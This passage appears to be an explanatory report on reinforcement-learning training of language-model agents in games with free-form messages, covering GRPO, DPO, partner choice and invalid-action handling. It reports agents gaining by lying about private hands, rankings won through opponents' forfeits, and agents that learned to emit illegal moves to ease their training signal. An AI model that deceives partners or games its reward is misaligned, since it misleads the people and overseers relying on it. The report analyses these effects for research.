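# Training language-model agents in multi-agent games with natural-language communication

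## What does it mean to train a language model in a game where players can talk?

A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Researchers can use reinforcement learning to train such a model in games where several players exchange free-form messages before they act. The model plays and receives a score, and training makes the outputs that preceded good scores more likely. A language model that plays one role in such a game, writing both the messages and the moves, is called an agent. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each output in each situation. The model's weights, which are the numbers that training changes, determine this policy.

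Fine-tuning usually scores each of a language model's answers separately. In *GameTalk*, Conchello Vendrell, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) argue that this suits negotiation and joint decisions poorly, because nobody can judge a remark until the conversation ends. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) are concerned that developers train agents as though everyone else were a passive part of the environment, even though agents with conflicting goals are starting to interact. Both groups use small open models, a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 in *GameTalk* and mainly the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 in Piche and colleagues' paper.

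### The parts of a game

The game may give each player private information, such as a card the others can't see. The players take turns sending messages and then make moves. Only the moves count under the rules. At the end, each player gets a numerical payoff. In the bargaining game of *GameTalk*, a buyer and a seller haggle over how many units to trade and at what price, and each side's payoff is what it gains from the deal.

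Mathematically, this is a Markov game. It consists of a set of states, the actions available to each player in each state, a reward function for each player, and probabilities for the starting state and for the next state given the current state and the players' actions. With language models, the state is mostly text. In *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a system for training models on two-player games, each action is a complete written response rather than a single token.

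The relationship between the players' payoffs matters most for the rest of this report. In a cooperative game, all players receive the same payoff, so a player who helps another also helps itself. In a zero-sum game, the payoffs add up to zero, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example. Mixed-motive games lie in between, with some room for joint gain and some conflict over who gets it.

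A social dilemma is a mixed-motive game in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. The best-known one is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Piche and colleagues use these payoffs, with Alice's first in each cell:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Alice defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Bob cooperates, Alice earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Bob defects, she earns 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. So she should defect either way, and so should Bob. They then earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating. Always defecting is the greedy play in this game. The game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is very likely in a language model's training data, so Piche and colleagues removed the name from the prompt and called the two moves A and B.

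### What messages can carry

The messages in these games are cheap talk, meaning that they don't directly affect payoffs and don't bind anyone. Adding a channel for such messages sometimes helps the players. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a minimal example. A sender sees whether the world is in state A or state B, each with probability one half, and a receiver has to pick the action that matches. Both earn 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Without messages, the receiver has to guess, and each player earns 0.5 on average. If the sender can transmit one of two symbols, both players can earn 1 every time.

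But even here, the channel may go unused. Suppose the sender emits symbols at random and the receiver ignores them. Neither gains by changing strategy alone, because the receiver would be listening to noise and the sender's messages would still be ignored. This makes their strategies an equilibrium, which game theorists call a babbling equilibrium. Every cheap-talk game has one. A training run that ends with an unused channel may therefore have converged, but to an undesired equilibrium.

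Conflict makes things worse. The classic result is due to the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, and Garrido-Merchán works through its numbers. Let the state be a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to act exactly at that number, while the sender wants an action that is higher by an amount $b$, the bias. If the receiver believed precise reports, the sender would inflate them, and the receiver would then stop believing them. What survives in equilibrium is a coarse report of which interval the state falls in, and the number of intervals $N$ can be no larger than the largest integer satisfying

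$$2bN(N-1) < 1.$$

A bias of 0.05 allows three intervals and a bias of 0.1 allows two. At 0.25 only one is left, so the message carries no information. A richer vocabulary doesn't raise the limit, because the limit comes from the conflict of interest.

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who means to defect wants the other to cooperate just as much as an honest player does. Both will therefore promise to cooperate, so the listener learns nothing from the promise.

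The evidence is mixed on whether players that learn by trial and error respect such limits. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), a benchmark of model honesty, cites simulations by Condorelli and Furlan in which messages between reinforcement learners tended to become less informative as the bias grew. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026), a theoretical analysis of a sender that learns more slowly than its receiver, concludes that learning never settles on a stable language when preferences are misaligned. Yet it describes the information that passed between Condorelli and Furlan's learners as substantial.

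Language models also differ from the learners in these theoretical models because they already know English when training starts, while those learners have to give meaning to empty symbols. People depart from the theory too. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) lists laboratory studies in which human senders revealed more than was in their interest. It seems safest to read the equilibrium results as showing which behavior the incentives favor, not as predicting how agents will play early in training. The results also assume that the listener adapts, but a partner whose weights never change can keep believing false messages throughout training.

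### The training loop

Training begins by turning the game into text. A prompt gives the agent the rules, its role and its private information. In *GameTalk*, the agent first writes reasoning that the other player never sees, then either a message or a move. It marks each part with tags. An ordinary program reads the tags, passes messages to the other player, and applies moves to the game. Play continues until the game ends, and the program then computes the payoffs. One complete game played to collect training data is called a rollout.

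Then comes the update. Nobody has labelled any message as good or bad. All the learner has is the text it produced and the payoff that followed. A policy-gradient method changes the weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\sum_t A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at turn $t$, $y_t$ is what the agent wrote there, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gave to writing it. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the change in the weights that would make this output more likely. The number $A_t$, the advantage, determines whether to make that change or its opposite, and how strongly.

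The advantage is how much better an output did than the baseline, which is the result expected in that situation. Without a baseline, an update can reinforce poor play. For example, if every game's payoff is between 90 and 110, then 92 is a poor result, but an update that used the raw payoff would reinforce the outputs that led to it because 92 is positive.

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the update affects every token in it. Piche and colleagues give each token in a turn the same credit. The reasoning, message and move therefore all become more likely or less likely together, even though only the move may have mattered. A muddled message sent before a lucky win is also reinforced, and only many more games can correct this. The payoff never depends directly on the message, so a message can affect it only through what the other player does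 after reading it.

Many of the experiments use GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, whose baseline is the average reward of a group of comparable samples. In the form that *GameTalk* gives, the model writes $G$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_G$ to the same prompt $x$, these earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

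Suppose four samples earn 100, 100, 0 and 0. The mean is 50 and the standard deviation is 50, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training then maximizes

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\rho_i$ is the probability of response $i$ under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. Clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio far from 1 in a single step; Conchello Vendrell and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.2. In a long conversation it's much less obvious which samples count as comparable, and designs differ on that point.

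The last term is the KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the model as it was before this training. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average, over the trained model's own outputs, of the logarithm of the trained model's probability divided by the reference model's. It is zero when the models agree. A word that the trained model is ten times as likely to use as the reference model adds about 2.3 each time it appears. *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes such a term to preserve the model's general ability to follow instructions. The coefficient $\beta$, which sets the strength of the penalty, varies a lot. *GameTalk* uses 0.1, while Piche and colleagues use 0.001 in their coin and item games and no penalty in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The two groups scale their rewards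 differently, so these coefficients aren't strictly comparable.

Both groups train with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's original weights and adds small trainable matrices beside them. A square weight matrix with 4,000 rows has 16 million entries. At rank 32, which both groups chose, LoRA represents the change to that matrix as the product of two thin matrices with 256,000 entries in total, or 1.6 per cent as many. This is a large part of why the experiments are affordable. Piche and colleagues needed about 48 hours on a single H100 processor for each training run of their game with messages.

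### Choosing the partner

The agent needs another player to train with. The simplest choice is a fixed partner, another model whose weights do not change during training. The partner is then part of the learner's environment, so ordinary single-agent methods apply. Garrido-Merchán stresses that this holds only while the partner stays frozen. Conchello Vendrell and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama against a fixed copy of itself because they wanted strategies that work on imperfect opponents. An agent trained this way may learn little beyond the quirks of its one opponent.

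In self-play, the model plays against copies of itself. The same weights can play both roles, with a different prompt for each. The opponent improves along with the agent, which keeps the game challenging but also means that a strategy that beat an earlier copy may fail against the current one.

Liu and colleagues compared the two arrangements with models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. An agent training against a frozen Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite won none of its games at step 16 and 62.5 per cent at step 384. An agent in self-play consistently won between 50 and 53 per cent of its games against its own version from 16 steps earlier. Liu and colleagues interpret the rising win rate as a sign that the agent was exploiting its fixed opponent, and the stable one as a sign that self-play provided a steady challenge. The win rates alone don't establish this, because learning also raises a win rate, and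 an agent will win about half its games against a near-copy of itself whether or not it is improving. The self-play agents also did better on reasoning tests and on games outside the training set, which is stronger evidence.

Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, varied the strength of the opponent more systematically. Before training, their agent, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2, won 57 per cent of its games against random play, about half against itself, and from 35 down to 5 per cent against search programs of increasing strength. Self-play produced the most even mix of good and bad moves to learn from and the largest improvement. Duplicating the data from a stronger opponent to match the quantity from self-play made results worse. All six games were competitive and gave the players nothing to negotiate,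 so the results don't show whether self-play is also a good way to teach cooperation.

The compromise is to train against a pool of past versions. Piche and colleagues draw the opponent from a buffer of earlier agents in half of the games and use the current agent in the other half, because pure self-play can produce agents that beat their recent selves but lose to older ones. With LoRA, the buffer takes little storage, since each past version is only a small adapter. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026), which doesn't involve language models, uses a similar scheme. It picks the newest version as the opponent with a set probability, otherwise picks an older version uniformly at random, and keeps the same opponent for the whole game. The idea goes back to fictitious play, a procedure from the 1950s in which players respond to the record of past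 strategies rather than only the latest one. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) uses a simpler variant, in which the agent trains for 75 updates against its frozen predecessor and then becomes the frozen opponent for the next 75.

### One round of Trust-and-Split

Piche and colleagues designed Trust-and-Split, a simple game that combines a social dilemma with a need for communication. Two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. At the start of each round, the game deals each player a different hand from rock, paper and scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each coin at 1. Neither can see the other's hand. A player holding rock can't tell from that alone how much the coins are worth to them, because the opponent is equally likely to hold paper or scissors.

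Each player sends one message. Then both state, simultaneously, how many coins they want to keep. If the claims add up to ten or less, each player gets what it claimed. If they add up to more, the game divides the coins in proportion:

$$\text{coins for Alice} = 10 \times \frac{p_A}{\max(10,\; p_A + p_B)},$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the claims. Afterwards the game reveals both hands and both claims, and the next round begins.

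Say Alice has rock and Bob has scissors, so that the coins are worth 10 each to her and 1 each to him.

| What happens | Alice's coins | Bob's coins | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice claims 10, Bob claims 0 | 10 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Alice claims 10, Bob claims 5 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 66.7 | 3.3 | 35 |
| Both claim 10 | 5 | 5 | 50 | 5 | 27.5 |
| Bob says he has paper, Alice believes him and claims 0, Bob claims 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

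Alice and Bob get the most between them if Bob claims nothing, but then he gets nothing himself. If he claims all ten coins, he gets 5 and Alice loses 50, and her loss doesn't affect his payoff. Claiming more always brings him more coins, whatever Alice claims, so in a single round his best move is to claim ten. The same is true for her. If both are going to claim ten anyway, what they say beforehand makes no difference. If Alice is willing to step back for a player with a stronger hand, Bob gets even more by lying about his hand than by openly claiming all ten.

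A policy-gradient update based on this round alone would push Bob the same way. Among his sampled claims, the high ones earn more than the average, so they would become more likely.

Repeating the game changes the players' incentives because the hands change. Over many rounds, each player can expect to be the high-value player half the time. Each averages 50 a round if both always give the coins to whoever values them more, but only 27.5 if both always claim everything. If Bob's grab earns him 5 and Alice responds by claiming everything in the next round, his expected payoff in that round drops from 50 to at most 27.5. He loses at least 22.5, so one round of retaliation is enough to leave him worse off. Since the game reveals the hands, Alice can punish a lie in the same way.

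The threat of retaliation only works while there is a next round. The tenth round is the last, and players who know that can reason backwards from it and stop cooperating in every round. Piche and colleagues report that in practice it made no difference whether they trained on games of fixed or random length. The more serious difficulty is that players have to retaliate before retaliation can deter anyone. If Alice never punishes Bob, he keeps gaining by claiming everything, and if both players already claim everything in every round, neither can do better by stopping alone. The models Piche and colleagues trained with ordinary multi-agent GRPO ended up in this situation.

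## Do the agents follow the rules of the game, and does training fix it when they do not?

In Trust-and-Split, a legal move is a number from 0 to 10. A language model can still get this wrong because it can write any text, and a separate program then has to turn that text into a move. An action is invalid if the program can't read it or the rules forbid it. Invalid actions occurred in half of all games in one part of a competition, but in only about one game in 2,000 for a small model after reinforcement learning. Training explains part of that gap, and differences in how each game handles and counts errors explain another part.

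### Four kinds of failure

Sometimes the game program can't read an agent's output. In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide up to 20 units among three battlefields, and the larger force wins each field. Players must write their moves in square brackets, as in [A7 B7 C6]. If an agent writes "seven to A and the rest split evenly" instead, the program can't recognize a move, even if the plan is good.

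A correctly formatted move can still be illegal. For example, A9 B8 C7 uses 24 units, which is over the limit. This is an arithmetic error, so more training on the move format won't help.

An agent can also make an invalid move because its view of the game is out of date. In Secret Mafia, two of the six players secretly belong to the Mafia. At night the Mafia choose a victim and a doctor can protect someone, and by day the survivors talk and vote to eliminate a suspect. If the doctor tries to protect a player who was eliminated the day before, the move is invalid, although it would have been valid one round earlier.

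In games with messages, agents can also agree on shares that don't sum to the total. Suppose Alice and Bob have ten coins to divide in Trust-and-Split. Alice proposes that she take seven and Bob take four, Bob agrees, and both claim those amounts. Each claim is legal, so the program reports no error and scales the claims down, giving Alice 6.4 coins and Bob 3.6. In a game that pays nothing when the claims exceed the total, both would get nothing.

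### Half the games in Secret Mafia

*MINDGAMES* (Wang, Thöni, Kempinski and colleagues, 2026) analyzes errors in the MindGames competition at NeurIPS 2025. Seventy-six teams submitted 944 agents, which played 29,571 games. The teams improved their agents on an open ladder, then froze them for a final stage of 4,264 games. One division admitted only open models below 9 billion parameters, while the other had no size limit and included agents built on GPT-5.

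The competition's four games were Colonel Blotto, Secret Mafia, a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma and Codenames. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players exchange free-form messages and then choose whether to cooperate or defect with each opponent. In Codenames, two teams of two compete. One member of each team knows which words on a 25-word board belong to the team and gives a one-word clue to help the partner guess them. The clue may not contain any word on the board.

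| Game | Final-stage games | Games with a recorded error | Recorded causes | Effect of an invalid action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1,012 | 0% | None | The program substitutes "cooperate" |
| Colonel Blotto | 1,491 | 8.5% | Unreadable input (114), illegal allocation (11) | One retry, then loss of the game |
| Codenames | 879 | 38.6% | Illegal clue (339) | An illegal clue ends the game at once |
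| Secret Mafia | 882 | 50.3% | Invalid move (399), protecting an eliminated player (45) | One retry for a vote, then elimination; the program silently corrects the doctor and detective |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the program turned every unreadable decision into cooperation, so no game could end in an error, and the agents may have made mistakes that the zero doesn't count. The Codenames figure also leaves out malformed guesses, after which the partner only loses the rest of the turn.

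Wang and colleagues attribute both types of error in Secret Mafia to agents losing track of the game, but their own breakdown makes that doubtful. They classify about 80 per cent of the failures in the game's final stage as output that the program couldn't parse. The 45 attempts to protect an eliminated player clearly show an outdated view of the game, but most of the other 399 cases could be formatting mistakes.

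Error rates fell between the open ladder and the final stage, from 85.4 to 38.6 per cent in Codenames and from 77.9 to 50.3 per cent in Secret Mafia. Part of the improvement probably came from weaker agents dropping out rather than from better training, since the number of agents playing Codenames fell from 177 to 52 over the same period.

### Winning because others fail

The competition rated agents with TrueSkill, a system that updates each player's estimated skill according to who won and how surprising the result was. TrueSkill does not account for why a player won, so an agent can climb the ranking by following the rules while its opponents break them.

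This can easily happen in Secret Mafia. The Mafia win once they are at least as numerous as everybody else. They start with two players against four, and a killing on the first night leaves two against three. If one of those three then casts two invalid votes in a row, the program eliminates that player and the Mafia win without persuading anyone. The top-ranked agent in the small-model division made an error in only 4 of its 130 games, but an opponent made one in 129 of them. Opponents' fatal errors ended 61 of those games. Games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with 8 to 12 for a normal game.

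Each of the five best small-model agents played only one error-free game. If 49.7 per cent of all games were error-free, nearly all of those must have been played without these agents.

Wang and colleagues consider the Colonel Blotto ranking much more trustworthy. This seems right for the top three small-model agents, since they made no fatal errors in 446 games and benefited from only six by their opponents. The fourth-place result is less trustworthy. That agent, from a team called Corleone, won 73 of its 183 games (39.9 per cent), but its opponents forfeited 71 games, so nearly all of its wins came from forfeits.

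The paper's rule of thumb is that a ranking is not a reliable measure of strategy when more than about 30 per cent of games contain errors and the median failed game ends before half its expected length. The same caution applies to training, where a win by forfeit earns the same reward as any other win.

### What designers can do, and what it costs

The simplest remedy is to list the legal moves in the prompt, but this works only if the list is short. Colonel Blotto with 20 units and three fields has 1,771 legal allocations, and nobody could list every permissible clue in Codenames. Agents may also make illegal moves despite the list. The Secret Mafia prompt lists the valid targets when the Mafia choose their victim, yet the game had the highest error rate, although the errors may have occurred at other steps. And an agent that can rely on a list during training may never learn to track the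 game itself.

Designers can instead restrict the tokens that the model may output, a technique called constrained decoding. The team STARS did this with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, without changing its weights. The model had to fill in a fixed form and could write and run code to check its moves. The agent made no fatal errors in 105 games of Colonel Blotto but gave an illegal clue in 17 of 69 games of Codenames. A form can require one word and one number, but ensuring that the word isn't on the board takes a further check, and the checks the model wrote evidently missed many cases.

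Restricting tokens also changes the policy. Suppose a model gives a probability of 3 per cent to the token C, 1 per cent to D and 96 per cent to words such as "I" or "Let". If the program allows only C and D and rescales their probabilities, the agent plays C three times out of four. Its strategy then depends on two small probabilities that are a poor guide to what it would have chosen after finishing its sentence. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) avoided masking partly because it can alter the model's output scores in unexpected ways. Sampling repeatedly until a legal token appears is an alternative, but it takes more computing time.

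Retries and default moves keep the game going. A retry requires another response and helps only if the agent can correct itself. Default moves cause a less obvious problem, which is especially serious in social dilemmas. If the default is to cooperate, an agent that writes nonsense gets the same payoff as one that chooses to cooperate. A reward based only on the result therefore does not favor the readable answer, and any count of cooperative moves will include the nonsense.

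A penalty removes this ambiguity. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma2 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters on choice tasks and tic-tac-toe, without messages. If their program found no valid action in a response, it subtracted 5 from the reward and played a random move, so the agent still saw the rest of the game. Because a large penalty can outweigh the reward for playing well, they normalized the game's own rewards to limit this effect.

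Training can also use information about what went wrong. In2AI, the team that won the two MindGames divisions for the other three games, did this when it trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 by reinforcement learning. A checker tested whether each response had the required layout and whether the move was correctly formed and legal. When it found an error, it stopped the game and recorded what type it was. The training program then identified the player responsible.

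Codenames shows why it matters which agent caused an error. If an agent gives a good clue and its partner sends an unreadable reply, the game stops before anyone can tell how well the clue would have worked. In2AI left such clues out of the training data but kept the unreadable replies and penalized them. The finished agent made no fatal errors in 98 games of Colonel Blotto and gave illegal clues in 4 of 69 games of Codenames. This is a good record, but the team changed many things at once, so the results don't isolate the effect of the error reports.

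Giving a written memory to agents that lose track of the game can make them play worse if they have not been trained to use it. The team RLGaming reported that its 8-billion-parameter Secret Mafia agent won 25 per cent of its games with a refined prompt and 16.7 per cent after the team added notes and deductions about each player. Fine-tuning on games played by a stronger model raised the figure to 45 per cent. Win rates do not measure errors directly, but these results suggest that a small model has to learn how to use its own notes.

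Private reasoning can also leak into the chat, as when an agent accidentally reveals that it belongs to the Mafia. Legality checks won't catch this because the chat accepts any text. Another team, Tungsten, addressed the problem without training by asking its model to put its reasoning in a marked block and using an outside program to pass on only the public part.

### A payoff table with room for nonsense

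Garcia Segura and colleagues built the treatment of illegal moves into the game itself. Their training method, ShapeLLM, is for influencing what another learner learns, but the table they used for illegal moves is useful for any repeated game of this kind. The agents were copies of Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. They sent no messages and wrote a single token per move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, C means cooperate, D means defect, and every other token in the vocabulary counts as a third, illegal action. Alice's payoffs are:

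| | Bob writes C | Bob writes D | Bob writes anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice writes C** | 3 | 0 | Discarded |
| **Alice writes D** | 4 | 1 | Discarded |
| **Alice writes anything else** | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The four cells at the upper left are an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. The bottom row makes an illegal token worse for Alice than any legal result, whatever Bob does. In each game, the penalty is one point below the lowest regular payoff. In Chicken, two players who both drive straight ahead lose 5 each, so the penalty is −6. With a penalty of only −1, a player who expected a crash would do better to write an illegal token.

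The cells marked "Discarded" apply to the player who made a valid move when the other did not. If Alice writes C and Bob writes "Sure", Alice can't learn from the round whether cooperating was wise. Training skips the round for her, and Bob receives the penalty. The game history also omits the round, so later moves don't depend on it. Discarding rounds loses data, which becomes a serious problem if errors are common.

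Despite the penalty, some agents learned to produce more illegal tokens during training. They had little to gain from this, since even mutual defection gives a reward of 1. Garcia Segura and colleagues trace part of the problem to the value function, which predicts future reward and serves as the baseline. ShapeLLM's predictions covered long stretches of play and were badly wrong at first, so the prediction error dominated the update. An illegal token always earns the same penalty, which makes future reward easy to predict. Training could therefore reduce the total error by making the agent play badly. Giving the prediction error much less weight fixed this. GRPO has no value function, so it can't fail in this way.

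After training, illegal tokens made up about 2 per cent of actions in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 1 per cent in Chicken and 0.1 per cent in Matching Pennies, a zero-sum guessing game. If errors are independent, a player with a 2 per cent error rate will make at least one illegal action in about a third of 20-round games. The published scores leave out rounds with illegal actions, so they measure how well the agents do when everyone plays legally.

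### Stopping the game at the first mistake

*EpiAgent* (2026) punishes invalid actions more harshly. The player responsible loses 3 points, and the whole episode ends. The agents use the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and play two games. In Bargaining, a buyer and a seller exchange messages and offers for up to ten turns. In Kuhn Poker, which has no messages, each player gets one of three cards and can check or bet, or call or fold after a bet. An episode of Kuhn Poker lasts five rounds, after which the player with more chips earns 1 point and the other loses 1.

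The experiments compare several ways of using the model. A ReAct agent writes out its reasoning before each move. A Reflexion agent also criticizes its own play, and a Hypothetical Minds agent writes hypotheses about its opponent. EpiAgent, the paper's proposed method, first guesses the opponent's style and then chooses a move. Reinforcement learning trains both steps in self-play. The table gives the share of episodes in which each agent took an invalid action.

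| Agent | Reinforcement learning | Kuhn Poker | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | No | 22.54% | 0.00% |
| Reflexion | No | 47.84% | 0.36% |
| Hypothetical Minds | No | 55.34% | 0.00% |
| ReAct | Yes | 0.06% | 0.00% |
| EpiAgent | Yes | 0.05% | 0.00% |

About 120 updates of reinforcement learning reduced ReAct's error rate in Kuhn Poker from 22.54 to 0.06 per cent. This is the clearest comparison available, because the paper gives no error rate for EpiAgent before training. EpiAgent's rate after training was 0.05 per cent, or one episode in 2,000, and the difference between the two trained agents is too small to be meaningful.

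The untrained model made errors on fewer of its moves than 22.54 per cent suggests. If the agent moves once in each of five rounds, an error rate of about 5 per cent per move is enough to produce that figure, because small error rates add up quickly as a game goes on. More elaborate prompting made things worse here, much as the untrained memory did in Secret Mafia.

Ending the episode after an invalid action gives the learner a clear signal, but at first it mostly teaches the agent to make legal moves. If ten episodes of Kuhn Poker include five that end with an invalid action by the agent (reward −3), three legal wins (+1) and two legal losses (−1), the mean reward is −1.4. *EpiAgent* subtracts the mean reward for the player's role, so a legal loss gets an advantage of +0.4. Training would reinforce the losing play because it was legal. The reward mainly distinguishes good poker from bad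 only after invalid actions have become rare. The stopped games also provide no experience of the later rounds.

Reinforcement learning raised ReAct's reward in Kuhn Poker from about −0.80 to −0.01, averaged over its five opponents in one of the two seats. In episodes where neither player made an invalid action, the reward rose only from −0.189 to −0.026. The two sets of episodes aren't strictly comparable, but these figures suggest that about four fifths of the apparent gain came from avoiding errors, by the agent or by its opponents.

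The papers differ in too many ways to show that ending the game works better than ShapeLLM's milder penalty. They use different models and games, ShapeLLM's agents had no room to reason before moving, and one paper counts episodes while the other counts actions. The sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks unlikely tokens, also differed. Garcia Segura and colleagues used 1, which leaves the model's probabilities alone, while the evaluations of *EpiAgent* used 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them. The lower temperature alone could make an error-prone agent look almost perfect. If a model gives 98 per cent to a legal token and 2 per cent to an illegal one, it picks the illegal one 2 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, but only about 0.04 per cent of the time at 0.5.

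### Does training teach the rules or only the notation?

Kuhn Poker provides some evidence that agents learn actual rules. The same untrained model almost never made an invalid action in Bargaining, which also required a bracketed action inside answer tags, so it could evidently handle that kind of notation. *EpiAgent* attributes the errors in Kuhn Poker to the legal moves changing with the situation. Reinforcement learning nearly eliminated these errors, so the agents must have learned to connect the legal moves with what had happened in the game. Still, this is about as simple as such a rule can be: call or fold if there is a bet, otherwise check or bet.

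The rules of Codenames are much harder to follow. The notation is simple, but the agent has to find a word that suggests several words on the board while containing none of them. RLGaming found this game the least responsive to fine-tuning on recorded play. Even In2AI's agent, with its typed error reports, gave illegal clues in about 6 per cent of its games.

Training aimed at legality can also fail badly. The team Odyssean fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 2,845 selected moves to teach it the rules and the format. It then fine-tuned the model on reasoning from a much larger one and finally applied GRPO, varying the instructions so that the model wouldn't depend on one format. In the competition's final stage, Odyssean's small-model agent made a fatal error in 77 of 79 games of Colonel Blotto, about 60 per cent of all games with errors in that event. In2AI started from the same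 base model and had no fatal errors. Wang and colleagues don't explain Odyssean's errors, but such a consistent failure looks more like a mismatch in notation than bad judgment about troops.

Garcia Segura and colleagues partly tested sensitivity to wording by training new agents with prompts that put the payoffs in a table or listed the actions in reverse order. Illegal tokens affected between 0 and 4 per cent of rounds, close to the original results. But these agents trained with the new prompts, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent's moves remain legal when the notation changes after training. A more direct test would be to train an agent with one notation and then ask for another.

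Bargaining also has a rule that the program doesn't enforce. The prompt forbids a buyer to pay more than a private limit. The buyer earns 0 for a deal at the limit or for no deal, and a negative reward for a deal above it. Untrained ReAct buyers made no invalid actions, yet their reward averaged −0.142 in the episodes without violations by either side. They must therefore have sometimes agreed to pay more than their limit, and the program accepted those deals as valid. With reinforcement learning the average rose to 0.041, and EpiAgent reached 0.092. Training discouraged overpaying through the negative reward, but a positive average doesn't show that the agents stopped doing it.

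## Which fine-tuning method learns most from finished conversations?

Researchers have tried three main ways to train a model on the transcripts and player payoffs from finished games: imitating the best games, learning to prefer the better of two continuations of the same conversation, and using a policy gradient method such as GRPO. Imitation has produced the biggest gains with models that could hardly finish a game at first. Models that can already finish their games seem to learn more from comparing continuations, but it's still unclear which method uses the comparison best.

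### What each method keeps and throws away

Filtered behavior cloning is the simplest method. The model plays many games, a program keeps the ones with high scores, and supervised fine-tuning makes every response in those games more likely. STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) applies the same idea to reasoning problems by training a model on its own attempts that reached the right answer. Conchello Vendrell and colleagues adapted STaR to games by training on all of the agent's turns in the highest-scoring conversations.

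Fine-tuning only on successful games makes no use of the failed ones. It gives every turn in the kept games equal weight, so it reinforces a blunder if the agent went on to win anyway. A high score may also be due to luck when players start with different hands.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs. It takes two responses to the same situation $x$, a better one $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$, and minimizes

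$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Each fraction is the trained model's probability of writing that response divided by the reference model's. The loss falls as the better response's fraction rises relative to the worse one's. When training starts, the two models give each response the same probability, so the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the better response and halves that of the worse one, the loss falls to about 0.63.

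DPO ignores the margin between two responses, so a lead of 1 point counts as much as a lead of 100. It also can't learn from ties. Training can make both responses less likely, as long as the worse one's log-probability falls faster, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two log-probabilities.

GRPO uses the size of the rewards only relative to their spread within the group, so two samples that earn 100 and 0 get the same advantages as two that earn 51 and 50. If all the samples earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the group.

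Suppose an agent writes four continuations of one conversation, which earn 10, 9, 1 and 0. The table shows how strongly each method pushes the probability of each continuation up or down in its first update. Only the proportions within a column matter.

| Reward | Filtered behavior cloning | DPO, using all pairs | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 1.10 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.88 |
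| 0 | 0 | −3 | −1.10 |

The filter keeps responses with above-average rewards. The DPO column shows the number of pairs each response wins minus the number it loses. DPO pushes the best response three times as hard as the second best, even though their rewards differ by only one point. GRPO pushes the two almost equally.

### Deal or No Deal

*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) is an early test of filtered behavior cloning in negotiation. The model trained was GPT-3.5, the most capable model open to public fine-tuning at the time. Although GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, the study is unusually informative about what agents learn from their own successes.

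The game is Deal or No Deal, which Mike Lewis and colleagues introduced in 2017. Two players divide a collection of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player privately knows how many points each type of item is worth to it, and can score at most 10. The players chat until one submits a private proposal listing the items it wants. The other must then submit its own proposal without more discussion. If the two proposals add up exactly to the collection, each player scores the points for the items it requested; otherwise, both get zero.

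If one player's items are worth $X$ points and the other's are worth $Y$, the first player's reward is

$$R_1 = X + \lambda Y,$$

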